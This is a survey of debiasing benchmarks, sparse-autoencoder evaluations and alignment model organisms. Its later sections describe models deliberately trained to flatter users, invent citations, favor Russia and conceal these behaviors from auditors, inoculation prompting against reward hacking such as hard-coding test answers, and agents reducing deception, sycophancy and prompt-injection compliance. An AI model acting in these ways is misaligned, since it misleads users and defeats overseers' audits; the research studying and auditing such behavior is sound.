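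| Pretraining data | Images | Waterbirds: ERM | Waterbirds: JTT | Waterbirds: DFR | CheXpert: ERM | CheXpert: DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 1.2 million | 51.2% | 52.6% | 80.4% | 40.4% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-21K | 14 million | 69.9% | 73.8% | 87.2% | 47.5% | 69.1% |
| SWAG (Instagram photographs with hashtags) | 3.6 billion | 82.7% | 81.2% | 87.5% | 48.7% | 72.5% |
| LAION-2B (captioned web images, CLIP training) | 2.3 billion | 39.6% | 46.9% | 75.5% | 49.2% | 69.1% |

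On Waterbirds, switching the pretraining from ImageNet-1K to SWAG raised ERM's score by 31.5 points, far more than JTT gained over ERM with any of these pretrained networks. Keeping the ImageNet-1K pretraining and using DFR instead of ERM raised the score almost as much, by 29.2 points. With SWAG, DFR's lead over ERM shrank to 4.8 points.

On CheXpert, the method mattered much more. DFR beat ERM by at least 19.9 points with each kind of pretraining, while replacing ImageNet-1K pretraining with SWAG improved ERM by only 8.3 points. SWAG pretraining uses Instagram photographs, which presumably help a network classify birds more than X-rays.

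The paper concludes that larger and more diverse pretraining data help. LAION is an exception, because it has over two billion images but the lowest Waterbirds scores in the table. The training method used with LAION also differed, so the dataset may not be the cause of the low scores.

How researchers adapt a pretrained network can also matter. Li and colleagues measured how much accuracy fell when ImageNet objects appeared on random backgrounds instead of typical ones. It fell 5.4 points with ordinary training. With a SWAG network, it fell 10.4 points when they trained only a new final layer and 4.4 points when they fine-tuned the whole network.

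### Vision-language models without further training

CLIP and similar models can classify a dataset's images without training on that dataset. The user describes each class, for example as "a photo of a person with blonde hair", and the model picks the description that best fits the image. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models this way. The best had a worst-group accuracy of 89.2% on CelebA and 86.4% on UrbanCars, similar to the best debiasing methods that use group labels.

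That comparison favors the vision-language models somewhat, because 89.2% is the highest of 194 scores on the same test images. It also leaves out the problem that debiasing methods try to solve, because a model that never trains on the skewed dataset cannot learn a correlation from it, although it may have learned a similar one from the web.

A model's overall quality predicted its UrbanCars score poorly. Two models with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, 83.1% and 83.0%, scored 86.4% and 31.2% on the worst group in UrbanCars. Across all models, the rank correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on CelebA and 0.05 on UrbanCars. The amount of training data correlated more consistently with worst-group accuracy, at 0.57 on CelebA and 0.41 on UrbanCars.

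The descriptions may explain some of the low UrbanCars scores. Sarridis and colleagues described country cars as trucks, jeeps or pickups, but the dataset also counts vans as country cars. With other wordings, the correlation with model size rose from 0.05 to 0.19.

They did not test Waterbirds. *PRISM* (2025), which proposes a way to remove biases from CLIP, reports that an unmodified CLIP model has 38.3% worst-group accuracy there and 92.8% average accuracy. But this was an early model with a ResNet-50 image network, so its score is weak evidence about current ones.

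### Why researchers still use Waterbirds and CelebA

In 2023, Li and colleagues called Waterbirds the most widely used dataset for this problem, though they gave no count. Newer papers still use it. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) uses Waterbirds and CelebA to test a way to remove spurious concepts, and *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) includes both datasets in a comparison that extends to large models such as Llama 4 Scout. The table sorts these and eight other papers from 2025 and 2026 by the standard datasets they use. Papers in the last two rows may use both.

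| Standard datasets | Papers |
|---|---|
| Waterbirds and CelebA | *PRISM*; *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*; *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*; *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* |
| At least Waterbirds | *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*; *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*; Kumar |
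| At least CelebA | Sarridis and colleagues; Alloula and colleagues; Ye and colleagues |

At least seven of the ten papers use Waterbirds, and at least seven use CelebA. Several of the papers turned up in searches for the datasets' names, so they are not a random sample. The count shows that researchers still use both datasets, but not what share of the field still depends on them.

Researchers still use the older datasets partly because the group labels already exist. Sarridis and colleagues say they chose CelebA and UrbanCars because both are well established and have known groups. Li and colleagues could use UrbanCars to test methods that need shortcut labels, but not ImageNet, which has no such labels.

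Models also train quickly on small datasets. Alloula and colleagues trained 306 models in about 40 GPU-hours, roughly eight minutes each. In SubpopBench, a Waterbirds model trains for 5,000 steps and a CelebA model for 30,000. Shared code also saves work, as it did when Bell and colleagues reran SubpopBench.

Using the same dataset also lets researchers compare their scores with published ones, or reuse published scores for older methods, as Ye and colleagues did for LfF. This saves work, but it also keeps old baselines and tuning choices in use. Designers of new datasets still draw on the old ones. UrbanCars uses a 95% correlation because Waterbirds does, and Joshi and colleagues report results on Waterbirds and CelebA as well as on their own datasets.

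Reviewers may also expect to see the standard datasets, which would give authors another reason to include them, but none of these papers offers evidence for this.

### The case for keeping toy datasets

Researchers can change one property of a toy dataset and leave the rest alone. The two versions of SpuCoSun have the same scenes and labels, so differences in JTT's score must come from the objects or from variation between runs. Comparing Waterbirds with CelebA cannot isolate a cause, because they differ in size, subject, class balance and the strength of the correlation. The experiment that exposed LfF's weakness on rare biases also needed a toy dataset, because changing how often a bias occurs in COCO also changes the photographs in other ways.

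Known ground truth is just as useful. Alloula and colleagues could tell that grouping by sex was the wrong choice because they had chosen which attribute would cause the errors. They found similar patterns when they repeated the experiment on X-rays, portraits and text. That makes their conclusion more credible than a result on colored digits alone, although they imposed the same correlations on all four datasets.

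Small datasets take little compute, which should make strong baselines and repeated runs routine. Idrissi and colleagues' search over 50 settings per method would take far more compute on a large dataset. But many researchers have used the saved compute to test more methods instead of tuning ERM properly, and the UrbanCars baseline suggests that this continues on new datasets.

The main objection is that the problem is too easy because the people who build the datasets know which shortcut they put in. They label exactly the right attribute and often supply a validation set in which every group is well represented. The newer datasets help most when they remove one of these advantages. UrbanCars, for example, has two shortcuts, and a method can be tested with labels for only one of them.

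A failure on a toy dataset is often more informative than a high score. If a method increases reliance on a second shortcut in UrbanCars, its users know to check for the same problem in their own data. A high score is much less useful to them, because their data may contain shortcuts that nobody has labeled.

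## Toy debiasing tasks as tests of interpretability methods

In 2024, debiasing tasks entered alignment research through interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Researchers hoped to remove shortcuts that nobody had labeled. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) was motivated by alignment as well as bias. Training on human feedback rewards a language model for answers its overseers approve of. If approval and good behavior coincide in every training example, nobody can tell from the data which of the two the model has learned. Reweighting the data can't help either, because there are no exceptions to give more weight to. Marks's team therefore tried to edit the model itself.

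### Sparse autoencoders and SHIFT

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. A single number in such a list rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list *x* as a sum of a few directions:

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + \epsilon(x)$$

Each *v_i* is a learned direction, *f_i*(*x*) is its strength on this input, *b* is a constant, and ε(*x*) is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training requires no labels. It penalizes both the error and the total strength, so nearly all the strengths are zero on any one input. Researchers call each unit *i* a latent and interpret it by reading the texts on which it is strongest. One latent might respond mainly to words about women.

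Setting a latent to zero, or ablating it, removes its direction and leaves the rest of the activations alone. The SHIFT method (sparse human-interpretable feature trimming) uses ablation to edit a classifier built on a language model:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if each latent were zero, and keep the latents with large effects.
2. Have a person inspect each of these latents and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
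3. Ablate the irrelevant ones.
4. If desired, train the edited classifier further on the original data.

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The classifier used Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Step 1 found 67 latents, of which the researchers judged 55 irrelevant.

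| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Ablating 55 neurons, chosen with test-type labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Ablating 55 latents, chosen with test-type labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
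| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answers match gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. Ideally it is 50%. The first two columns imply that the original classifier correctly classified about 99% of male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of female professors and male nurses.

SHIFT performed nearly as well as the classifier trained on balanced data, without using any examples of female professors or male nurses. Most methods in earlier sections cannot work without such examples. Just Train Twice, for example, has to find exceptions to the correlation in the training set and repeat them. The comparison with neurons also supports the use of autoencoders. Marks's team could not interpret the neurons well enough to apply SHIFT to them, and choosing neurons with the help of balanced labels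 still gave much worse results than SHIFT did with autoencoder features.

The experiment is weaker evidence that SHIFT can find an unknown shortcut. The researchers had chosen gender as the spurious attribute before they judged the latents, and gender is easy to recognize in text. The table also lacks an obvious baseline, which is to delete pronouns and first names from the biographies. Anyone who knows that gender is spurious could do this, much as they could convert Colored MNIST to grayscale.

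Later papers used the biographies as a small benchmark. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaced the general autoencoder in SHIFT with a specialized one, which raised worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5%. Further training nearly closed the gap in one set of results (89.0% and 89.5%) but left a large one in another (57.1% and 88.5%), so it does not always make up for a weaker autoencoder. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports a method that performs about as well as SHIFT with fewer latents and less computing time.

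### From a debiasing task to a score for autoencoders

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned SHIFT into a way to rank autoencoders. Their benchmark applies eight metrics to more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. One metric is spurious correlation removal, or SCR. It starts with a linear classifier trained on a perfectly biased set, such as male professors and female nurses. A second classifier, trained to predict gender, identifies the *n* latents that contribute most to that prediction. SCR ablates them and measures the first classifier's accuracy on balanced data, without retraining it:

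$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

Here *A*_biased is the accuracy before ablation, and *A*_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended label. The score is the fraction of the gap between them that ablation closes. For example, the accuracies in the SHIFT table would give (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. SAEBench uses four pairs of professions, with gender as the spurious attribute, and four pairs of Amazon product categories, with review sentiment as the spurious attribute.

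Automating SHIFT's task changed what it tests. SHIFT was appealing because a person could spot the shortcut without labels for it, whereas SCR uses those labels to choose the latents. Karvonen's team used labels to avoid the cost and possible bias of a language model judge, and checked that the chosen latents matched the intended concepts. But a researcher with gender labels for a balanced set of biographies could train on that set and wouldn't need SHIFT. SCR therefore measures whether an autoencoder keeps gender and profession in separate latents. Separate latents are useful for SHIFT, but a high SCR score doesn't show that people can find unknown shortcuts.

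Rankings on SCR agree with those on some other metrics but not all. Among autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka design, which learns broad and detailed concepts at the same time, had the best SCR scores at the usual levels of sparsity. It also led on four other metrics, including sparse probing, which tests how well one or a few latents can identify a labeled concept. But it came fifth of seven on the traditional measure, which is how accurately an autoencoder reproduces activations when few latents are active. *SAEBench* treats this disagreement as a reason to use many metrics and warns against combining them into one score.

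*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports a similar disagreement between metrics. Autoencoders trained to preserve the language model's output preserved its predictions about as well as others did, but scored notably worse on SCR and three other SAEBench metrics.

Matryoshka's lead on SCR also disappeared on the smaller model Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that small models represent concepts such as profession too weakly for the metric to work. This explanation is less convincing because, in the original SHIFT experiment, a classifier on the even smaller Pythia-70M reached 93.0% accuracy when trained on balanced data. That experiment used only one pair of professions, though, and other pairs may be harder.

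### The 2026 audit of SAEBench

One of SAEBench's creators has since advised researchers to stop using SCR. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured how much scores vary when the same test is rerun on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. If the standard deviation over five runs is *s*, two single-run scores must differ by about 3.93*s* to be significantly different at the 95% level.

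| Metric | Score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing on 113 tasks, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| SCR, 10 latents ablated | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents ablated | 0.351 | 0.086 |

This noise probably doesn't explain Matryoshka's lead on Gemma-2-2B. *SAEBench* reports margins of 30% to 40% on SCR. If those margins are relative, they would be at least 0.05 on a score near 0.17. Noise is more of a problem for the small design changes that most papers test. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants three times each, and with 10 latents ablated, a different variant scored highest on SCR each time.

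The second test tracked scores during training. With 10 latents ablated, two of four autoencoders scored lower on SCR as training went on, even though they were getting better at reproducing activations.

For the third test, Chanin made artificial activations from 16,384 known directions and measured each autoencoder's quality directly by how closely its directions matched the true ones. With 10 latents ablated, SCR had a rank correlation of 0.65 with true quality, but it ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents ablated, the correlation was −0.64. A possible reason is that a perfect autoencoder needs only one or two latents to represent the spurious concept, so ablating 500 also removes information that the classifier needs.

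The artificial data may not resemble a real language model, and small changes to the data moved the correlation for 10 latents between 0.90 and −0.10. That range is a reason not to trust the metric for close comparisons, but SCR does detect gross failures. When Chanin shuffled an autoencoder's directions so that they no longer matched their strengths, its SCR score fell from 0.208 to about zero. Its scores on sparse probing and automated interpretability tests did not change beyond noise, because those tests use only the strengths.

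Chanin also compared how the less noisy metrics ranked the autoencoders. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 for four very different autoencoders and 0.08 for the four Matryoshka variants. Which of several similar designs looks best therefore depends largely on the metric.

Chanin found the 113-task version of sparse probing the most reliable, though it also struggled to separate similar designs. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) uses those tasks and averages over five training runs. But *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (November 2026) still reports SCR.

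Even a reliable ranking may not show whether any of the autoencoders are good. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed either the directions or the pattern of active latents at random. These partly random autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing a model's behavior. Chanin's fully random autoencoder did much worse than a trained one on all six metrics in the audit, so the metrics can detect an autoencoder that has learned nothing, but they seem unable to show that an autoencoder has learned the right directions.

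### AxBench and simple baselines for steering

Ranking autoencoders against one another doesn't show whether they are better than simpler tools. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two tasks. In concept detection, a method has to recognize whether a text contains a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In steering, it has to make a language model include the concept in its answers.

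The benchmark takes 500 concepts from published descriptions of autoencoder latents for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, a language model wrote training examples, and the supervised methods received 144 of them. A language model also judged the steered answers, giving 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three:

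$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer that gets 0 on any of the three scores 0 overall, and every other answer scores at least 1.

| Method | Detection (area under the ROC curve) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (Wu's own method) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
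| Autoencoder, latent chosen with training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | – |

Difference in means averages the activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction.

The detection result depends mostly on how researchers choose the latent. Using the training examples to choose it closes 90% of the gap between autoencoders and difference in means. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor automatic descriptions partly explain the low score. The task is also easy, since a classifier that only counts words scores 0.914. A method could do well by recognizing the vocabulary the language model used to write the examples, which is itself a spurious feature.

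The steering result is harder to dismiss. The autoencoder's average score of 0.165 means at least 83% of its answers failed completely on one of the three criteria. Choosing the latent with training examples did not help. The methods also rank differently on the two tasks, with the linear probe almost the best at detection but worse than the autoencoder at steering.

### Replies on steering

Several replies argue that AxBench used the wrong latents. A latent can be active on texts about a concept but have little effect on what the model writes. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) therefore scores latents by their effect on the output and drops those with low scores. On Gemma-2-9B, this nearly tripled the autoencoder's steering score. The autoencoder became the best activation-based method at one layer and reached 90.7% of the best method's score at the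 other.

That comparison may favor autoencoders. At the second layer, AxBench reports scores of 0.191 for autoencoders and 0.630 for ReFT-r1. Tripling the autoencoder score gives 0.57, about 90.7% of ReFT-r1's. This suggests that the autoencoder average covers only the concepts that passed the filter, while the ReFT-r1 average covers all 500. Even the tripled score is only about half of prompting's 1.075 at that layer.

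This filter has also not helped in every setting. *From Input to Output* (2026) measured steering scores on one layer of Gemma-2-2B while varying how many concepts the filter kept. A new filter scored 30.5% higher than the old one and 23.2% higher than no filter, so the old filter scored about 6% lower than no filter. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) proposes another rule for choosing latents, which beat the old filter on all three models tested. An autoencoder's steering score therefore depends partly on the rule used to choose its latents.

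Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, went further and replaced the automatic descriptions. They matched latents to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches per site. For several sites, these latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline. The comparison is loose because the LoRA scores came from other concepts and layers, and they chose the steering strength separately for each latent. With the original descriptions, 100 random latents scored about as low as Wu and colleagues had reported.

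Prompting still did better. Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting is an unfair baseline because developers train language models to follow prompts. Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Prompting is the sensible way to get a poem about baseball, but it can't show whether a latent represents baseball. Steering with the latent is a reasonable test of that. AxBench's conclusion that autoencoders are a poor practical means of control has survived the replies, but its low scores are weaker evidence about whether latents have the meanings researchers give them.

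The metric itself is sometimes wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the judge gave a concept score of 0 to some answers that clearly matched the concept.

### Probing with scarce, noisy or shifted data

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tests sparse autoencoders on probing, a task that seemed to favor them. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, from a language model's activations. When training examples are few or faulty, a probe on raw activations might learn irrelevant patterns, so it could help to train the probe on autoencoder latents that already represent meaningful concepts.

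They collected 113 yes-or-no datasets and trained probes on Gemma-2-9B. The autoencoder probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes. The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers on raw activations. Besides ordinary conditions, the study covered four difficult ones:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
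- **Class imbalance:** between 5% and 95% of examples in the positive class.
- **Label noise:** up to half of the training labels flipped.
- **Shifted data:** eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language.

For the ordinary, scarce and imbalanced conditions, the researchers asked whether autoencoders would help someone who already had the baselines. They used validation data to choose the best of the five standard methods and recorded its test score, then repeated this with autoencoder probes among the options. This avoids the common mistake of trying many autoencoders and reporting whichever does best on the test set.

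In ordinary conditions, an autoencoder probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including these probes slightly lowered the average test score. They gave no meaningful improvement with scarce or imbalanced data either. With noisy or shifted data, validation scores would have been misleading, so the study compared autoencoder probes directly with logistic regression, which did better on average in both cases.

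A follow-up experiment shows how much the baseline matters. Bricken and colleagues had reported in 2024 that autoencoder probes were slightly better than ordinary ones. Their probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni's team had used only the last token (a word or part of a word). When the team switched to the highest value, the share of datasets on which autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they gave the baseline a similar advantage by using a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. These percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins on 46 datasets, although the paper describes a sample of 60. The rise and the fall therefore rest on few datasets, but the direction matches the Waterbirds results, where better-tuned ordinary training removed most of the gain from group DRO.

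The task may also have given autoencoders little chance to outperform logistic regression. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a list of the model's true concepts might improve probes only slightly, because raw activations already contain the same information. If so, losing to logistic regression is not evidence that the latents are wrong. This also limits Chanin's recommendation, because the most reliable metric for ranking autoencoders measures a task on which logistic regression usually beats all of them.

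Kantamneni's team used the same datasets to test eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, using autoencoders from SAEBench. Newer designs had slightly higher probing scores, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Negative results of this kind have affected research priorities. Chanin cites a 2025 progress update in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that autoencoders did poorly on practical tasks, including one related to safety, and announced that it was making autoencoder research a lower priority.

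Kantamneni and colleagues also returned to SHIFT's original purpose, finding shortcuts that nobody had labeled. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, one autoencoder latent separated the two classes fairly well but responded mainly to punctuation. The researchers then noticed that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a period and the human texts in a space. The autoencoder had successfully helped them find a shortcut that nobody had planted, but it was not necessary for the discovery. When they ran the logistic regression probe over a large collection of other text, the probe also responded most strongly to punctuation.

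Another case shows a weakness in SHIFT's second step. The task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the best latent was automatically described as "mentions of living rooms", so a person judging relevance would surely keep it. But the latent's area under the ROC curve fell from 0.99 on English text to 0.64 when the text was translated into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

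## Alignment interventions tested on models trained to misbehave

SHIFT and SAEBench took their test cases from debiasing research. Alignment researchers also make their own test cases by training a language model to have a specific flaw, such as agreeing with users who are wrong. They call the result a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

Researchers need models trained to misbehave, called model organisms, because nobody has a full list of the flaws in an ordinary model. If an auditing tool suggests that a chatbot secretly favors one country, researchers can't use that finding to judge the tool unless they know whether it's true. With a model organism, they know because they planted the flaw. Group labels provide the same kind of knowledge on Waterbirds. In both cases, people who want to fix a real system usually lack this knowledge.

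### Side effects of planting a flaw

*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) checked what 11 earlier papers had measured about their models. All 11 reported how often the model showed the planted flaw, but none fully reported how well it could still hold an ordinary conversation.

Wang and colleagues then took 80 small models from an existing collection, each with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original models had been trained to copy example answers (supervised fine-tuning). The researchers planted the same rules again by training on pairs of better and worse answers. The original models had 85.7% of the base model's chat quality and scored only 46.7% on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. The new versions did significantly better on both.

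The damage also affected a test of interpretability tools. One tool, the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into words, improved most at revealing the hidden rule in the models whose knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), where the logit lens's success correlated at 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test. Those models share one small base model and only three planted quirks, so they are not 19 independent cases.

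A tool may fail on a model organism because crude training damaged the model. It may also succeed too easily, because training on narrow data can leave a trace in the activations that reveals the flaw.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) varied the training method in *AuditBench*. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behavior, they trained some copies on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained other copies on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown the behavior.

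Many of these models confessed to their behavior when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to confess. One method used supervised fine-tuning on conversations without confessions. The other, KTO, also penalized the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviors with two ways of instilling them and two ways of hiding them gives 56 models.

An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run succeeded if a judge model found the right answer among the ten. The agent could chat with the model it was investigating in all 13 set-ups, and it had one extra tool in 12 of them. Each set-up had 16 runs per model.

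Three of the tools change how the model produces text. In text completion, the model continues a raw passage instead of answering a question. In user sampling, it writes the user's message. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer. In the scaffolded version of each tool, a second language model writes up to 100 varied inputs at once.

| Extra tool | Success over all 56 models |
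|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

Success rates within these averages differ widely by training method. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two sets of models trained on documents, but its overall score implies an average of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. This is probably because a model trained on documents about its own flaw tends to write more of them when it continues raw text. The tool's first place therefore depends on half of the benchmark's models having been trained on documents, which suits its method.

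Five white-box tools, which read or change activations, even switched from helping to hurting:

| How the behavior was planted | How the model learned to hide it | Average effect of white-box tools compared with chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised fine-tuning | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Supervised fine-tuning | Less than 1 point either way |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

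On the hardest models, those trained on conversations and then with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

The small negative effects may be noise. Each row covers only 14 behaviors, so one behavior can noticeably move an average. For example, sparse autoencoders raised detection of one model's opposition to AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8, which alone adds 3.1 points to that tool's average for the row. Tuning may also have contributed, because Sheshadri and colleagues chose the tools' settings on 12 of the models, none trained with KTO, and kept those 12 in the final results.

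The ranking of the tools also changed with the behavior. With Petri's transcripts, the agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. For a model that withholds information to protect animals, the transcripts lowered the count from 60 to 37, apparently because the agent followed Petri's leads instead of exploring on its own. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might use the tools better.

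Training the models to misbehave had side effects here too. An error in the KTO data caused some models to write the user's next message after their own answer. Sheshadri's team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran every experiment. Three of the retrained models averaged 95.4% of the base model's scores on instruction-following tests, though they sometimes wandered off topic or made up facts.

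### Inoculation prompting

Auditing tools look for a flaw that is already there. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried to stop a model from learning one when the training data teach it along with a useful skill. The method has three steps:

1. Add an instruction to each training prompt that asks for the unwanted behavior. If the example solutions cheat, the prompt asks for code that works only on the given test.
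2. Fine-tune the model on the original answers.
3. Leave the instruction out when using the model.

The instruction already accounts for the bad answers, so training should do less to make them the model's default. Experiments in four settings tested this. The main baseline left the training prompts unchanged and added an instruction against the behavior at test time.

| Task | Unwanted behavior in the training data | Result |
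|---|---|---|
| Python problems | Hard-coding the answer to the visible test | All four inoculation prompts beat the baseline, and two gave more correct solutions than the model had produced before training |
| Restaurant reviews | Predicting higher ratings when a review mentions ambiance | The best of six prompts recovered most of the lost accuracy, and the worst still beat the baseline |
| Greatest common divisors | Agreeing with the user's answer | Most prompts asserting that the user was right reduced agreement with wrong answers, but prompts asking for praise mostly did not |
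| Replies to Reddit posts | Harassment | Four of five prompts beat the baseline |

The restaurant task is a spurious-correlation dataset of the kind used in debiasing research. Every training review that mentions ambiance has a rating of 3 or 4, every other review has a rating of 0 to 2, and the test set reverses the pattern. Like SHIFT, inoculation can work when the training data has no exceptions to the pattern, but someone has to know what the spurious attribute is. Inoculation instructions that named food or shoe size instead of ambiance did much worse.

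The task also has an obvious workaround that Wichers and colleagues did not report as a baseline. They added a list of topics to each review to make the correlation easier to learn, and anyone who knew that ambiance was spurious could delete the list. But inoculation also beat all the baselines they tested in a version where the spurious topic was food and the reviews had no topic lists, so its success does not depend on the lists.

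Small changes in the prompt's wording mattered. On the divisor task, telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was. Wichers's team suggests choosing a prompt by measuring, before training, how strongly each candidate brings out the unwanted behavior. In four cases, this measure correlated with the prompt's later success at 0.57 to 0.90. The method failed in a fifth case, where the base model did not follow the instructions at all.

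Models that refuse harmful requests may cause a similar problem. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to bring out behavior such as giving bad medical advice, possibly because the original model refused.

A more serious weakness is that the suppressed behavior can return when the test prompt resembles the inoculation prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that it returns more strongly when the two prompts produce similar activations. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports results for a variant of the method that uses an invented word. On questions unlike those in training, the rate of misaligned answers was 0.17 with the default prompt, 0.27 when the prompt mentioned a sandbox, 0.33 when it mentioned a simulation and 0.37 when it mentioned a quarantine.

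A test that used only neutral prompts would miss this, just as average accuracy on Waterbirds hides the errors on waterbirds on land. It may be possible to reduce the problem. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tested a modified version of inoculation against the ordinary one. In all 36 comparisons that used prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait, the modified version let less of the trait through, and 33 of the differences were statistically clear.

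### Automated researchers and ten measured failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The target models were public and had 2 to 7 billion parameters. Nobody had deliberately trained them to show these failures, but for each failure the researchers picked a model with plenty of room to improve.

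Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received its scores and tried again. Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. The score on benchmark *b* was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

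The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards improvement on every benchmark. A method that closes 60%, 60% and 1% of three gaps scores 15%, although the ordinary average is 40%.

Chen and colleagues then used three kinds of test that the agents had not optimized:

- A held-out benchmark for each failure. The method with the highest score in the search beat the untrained model on all ten.
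- Petri audits, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 invents new scenarios, talks to the model and rates its worst behavior from 1 to 10. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every failure and length of conversation.
- Larger models, between 1.8 and 4.7 times the size of the originals. The gains on the held-out benchmarks remained.

The Petri audits are the cleanest of these tests because the researchers used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods before running the audits. In three-turn audits, the rating for prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output) fell from 8.7 to 2.1. The rating for deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, so the corrected model still deceived a good deal.

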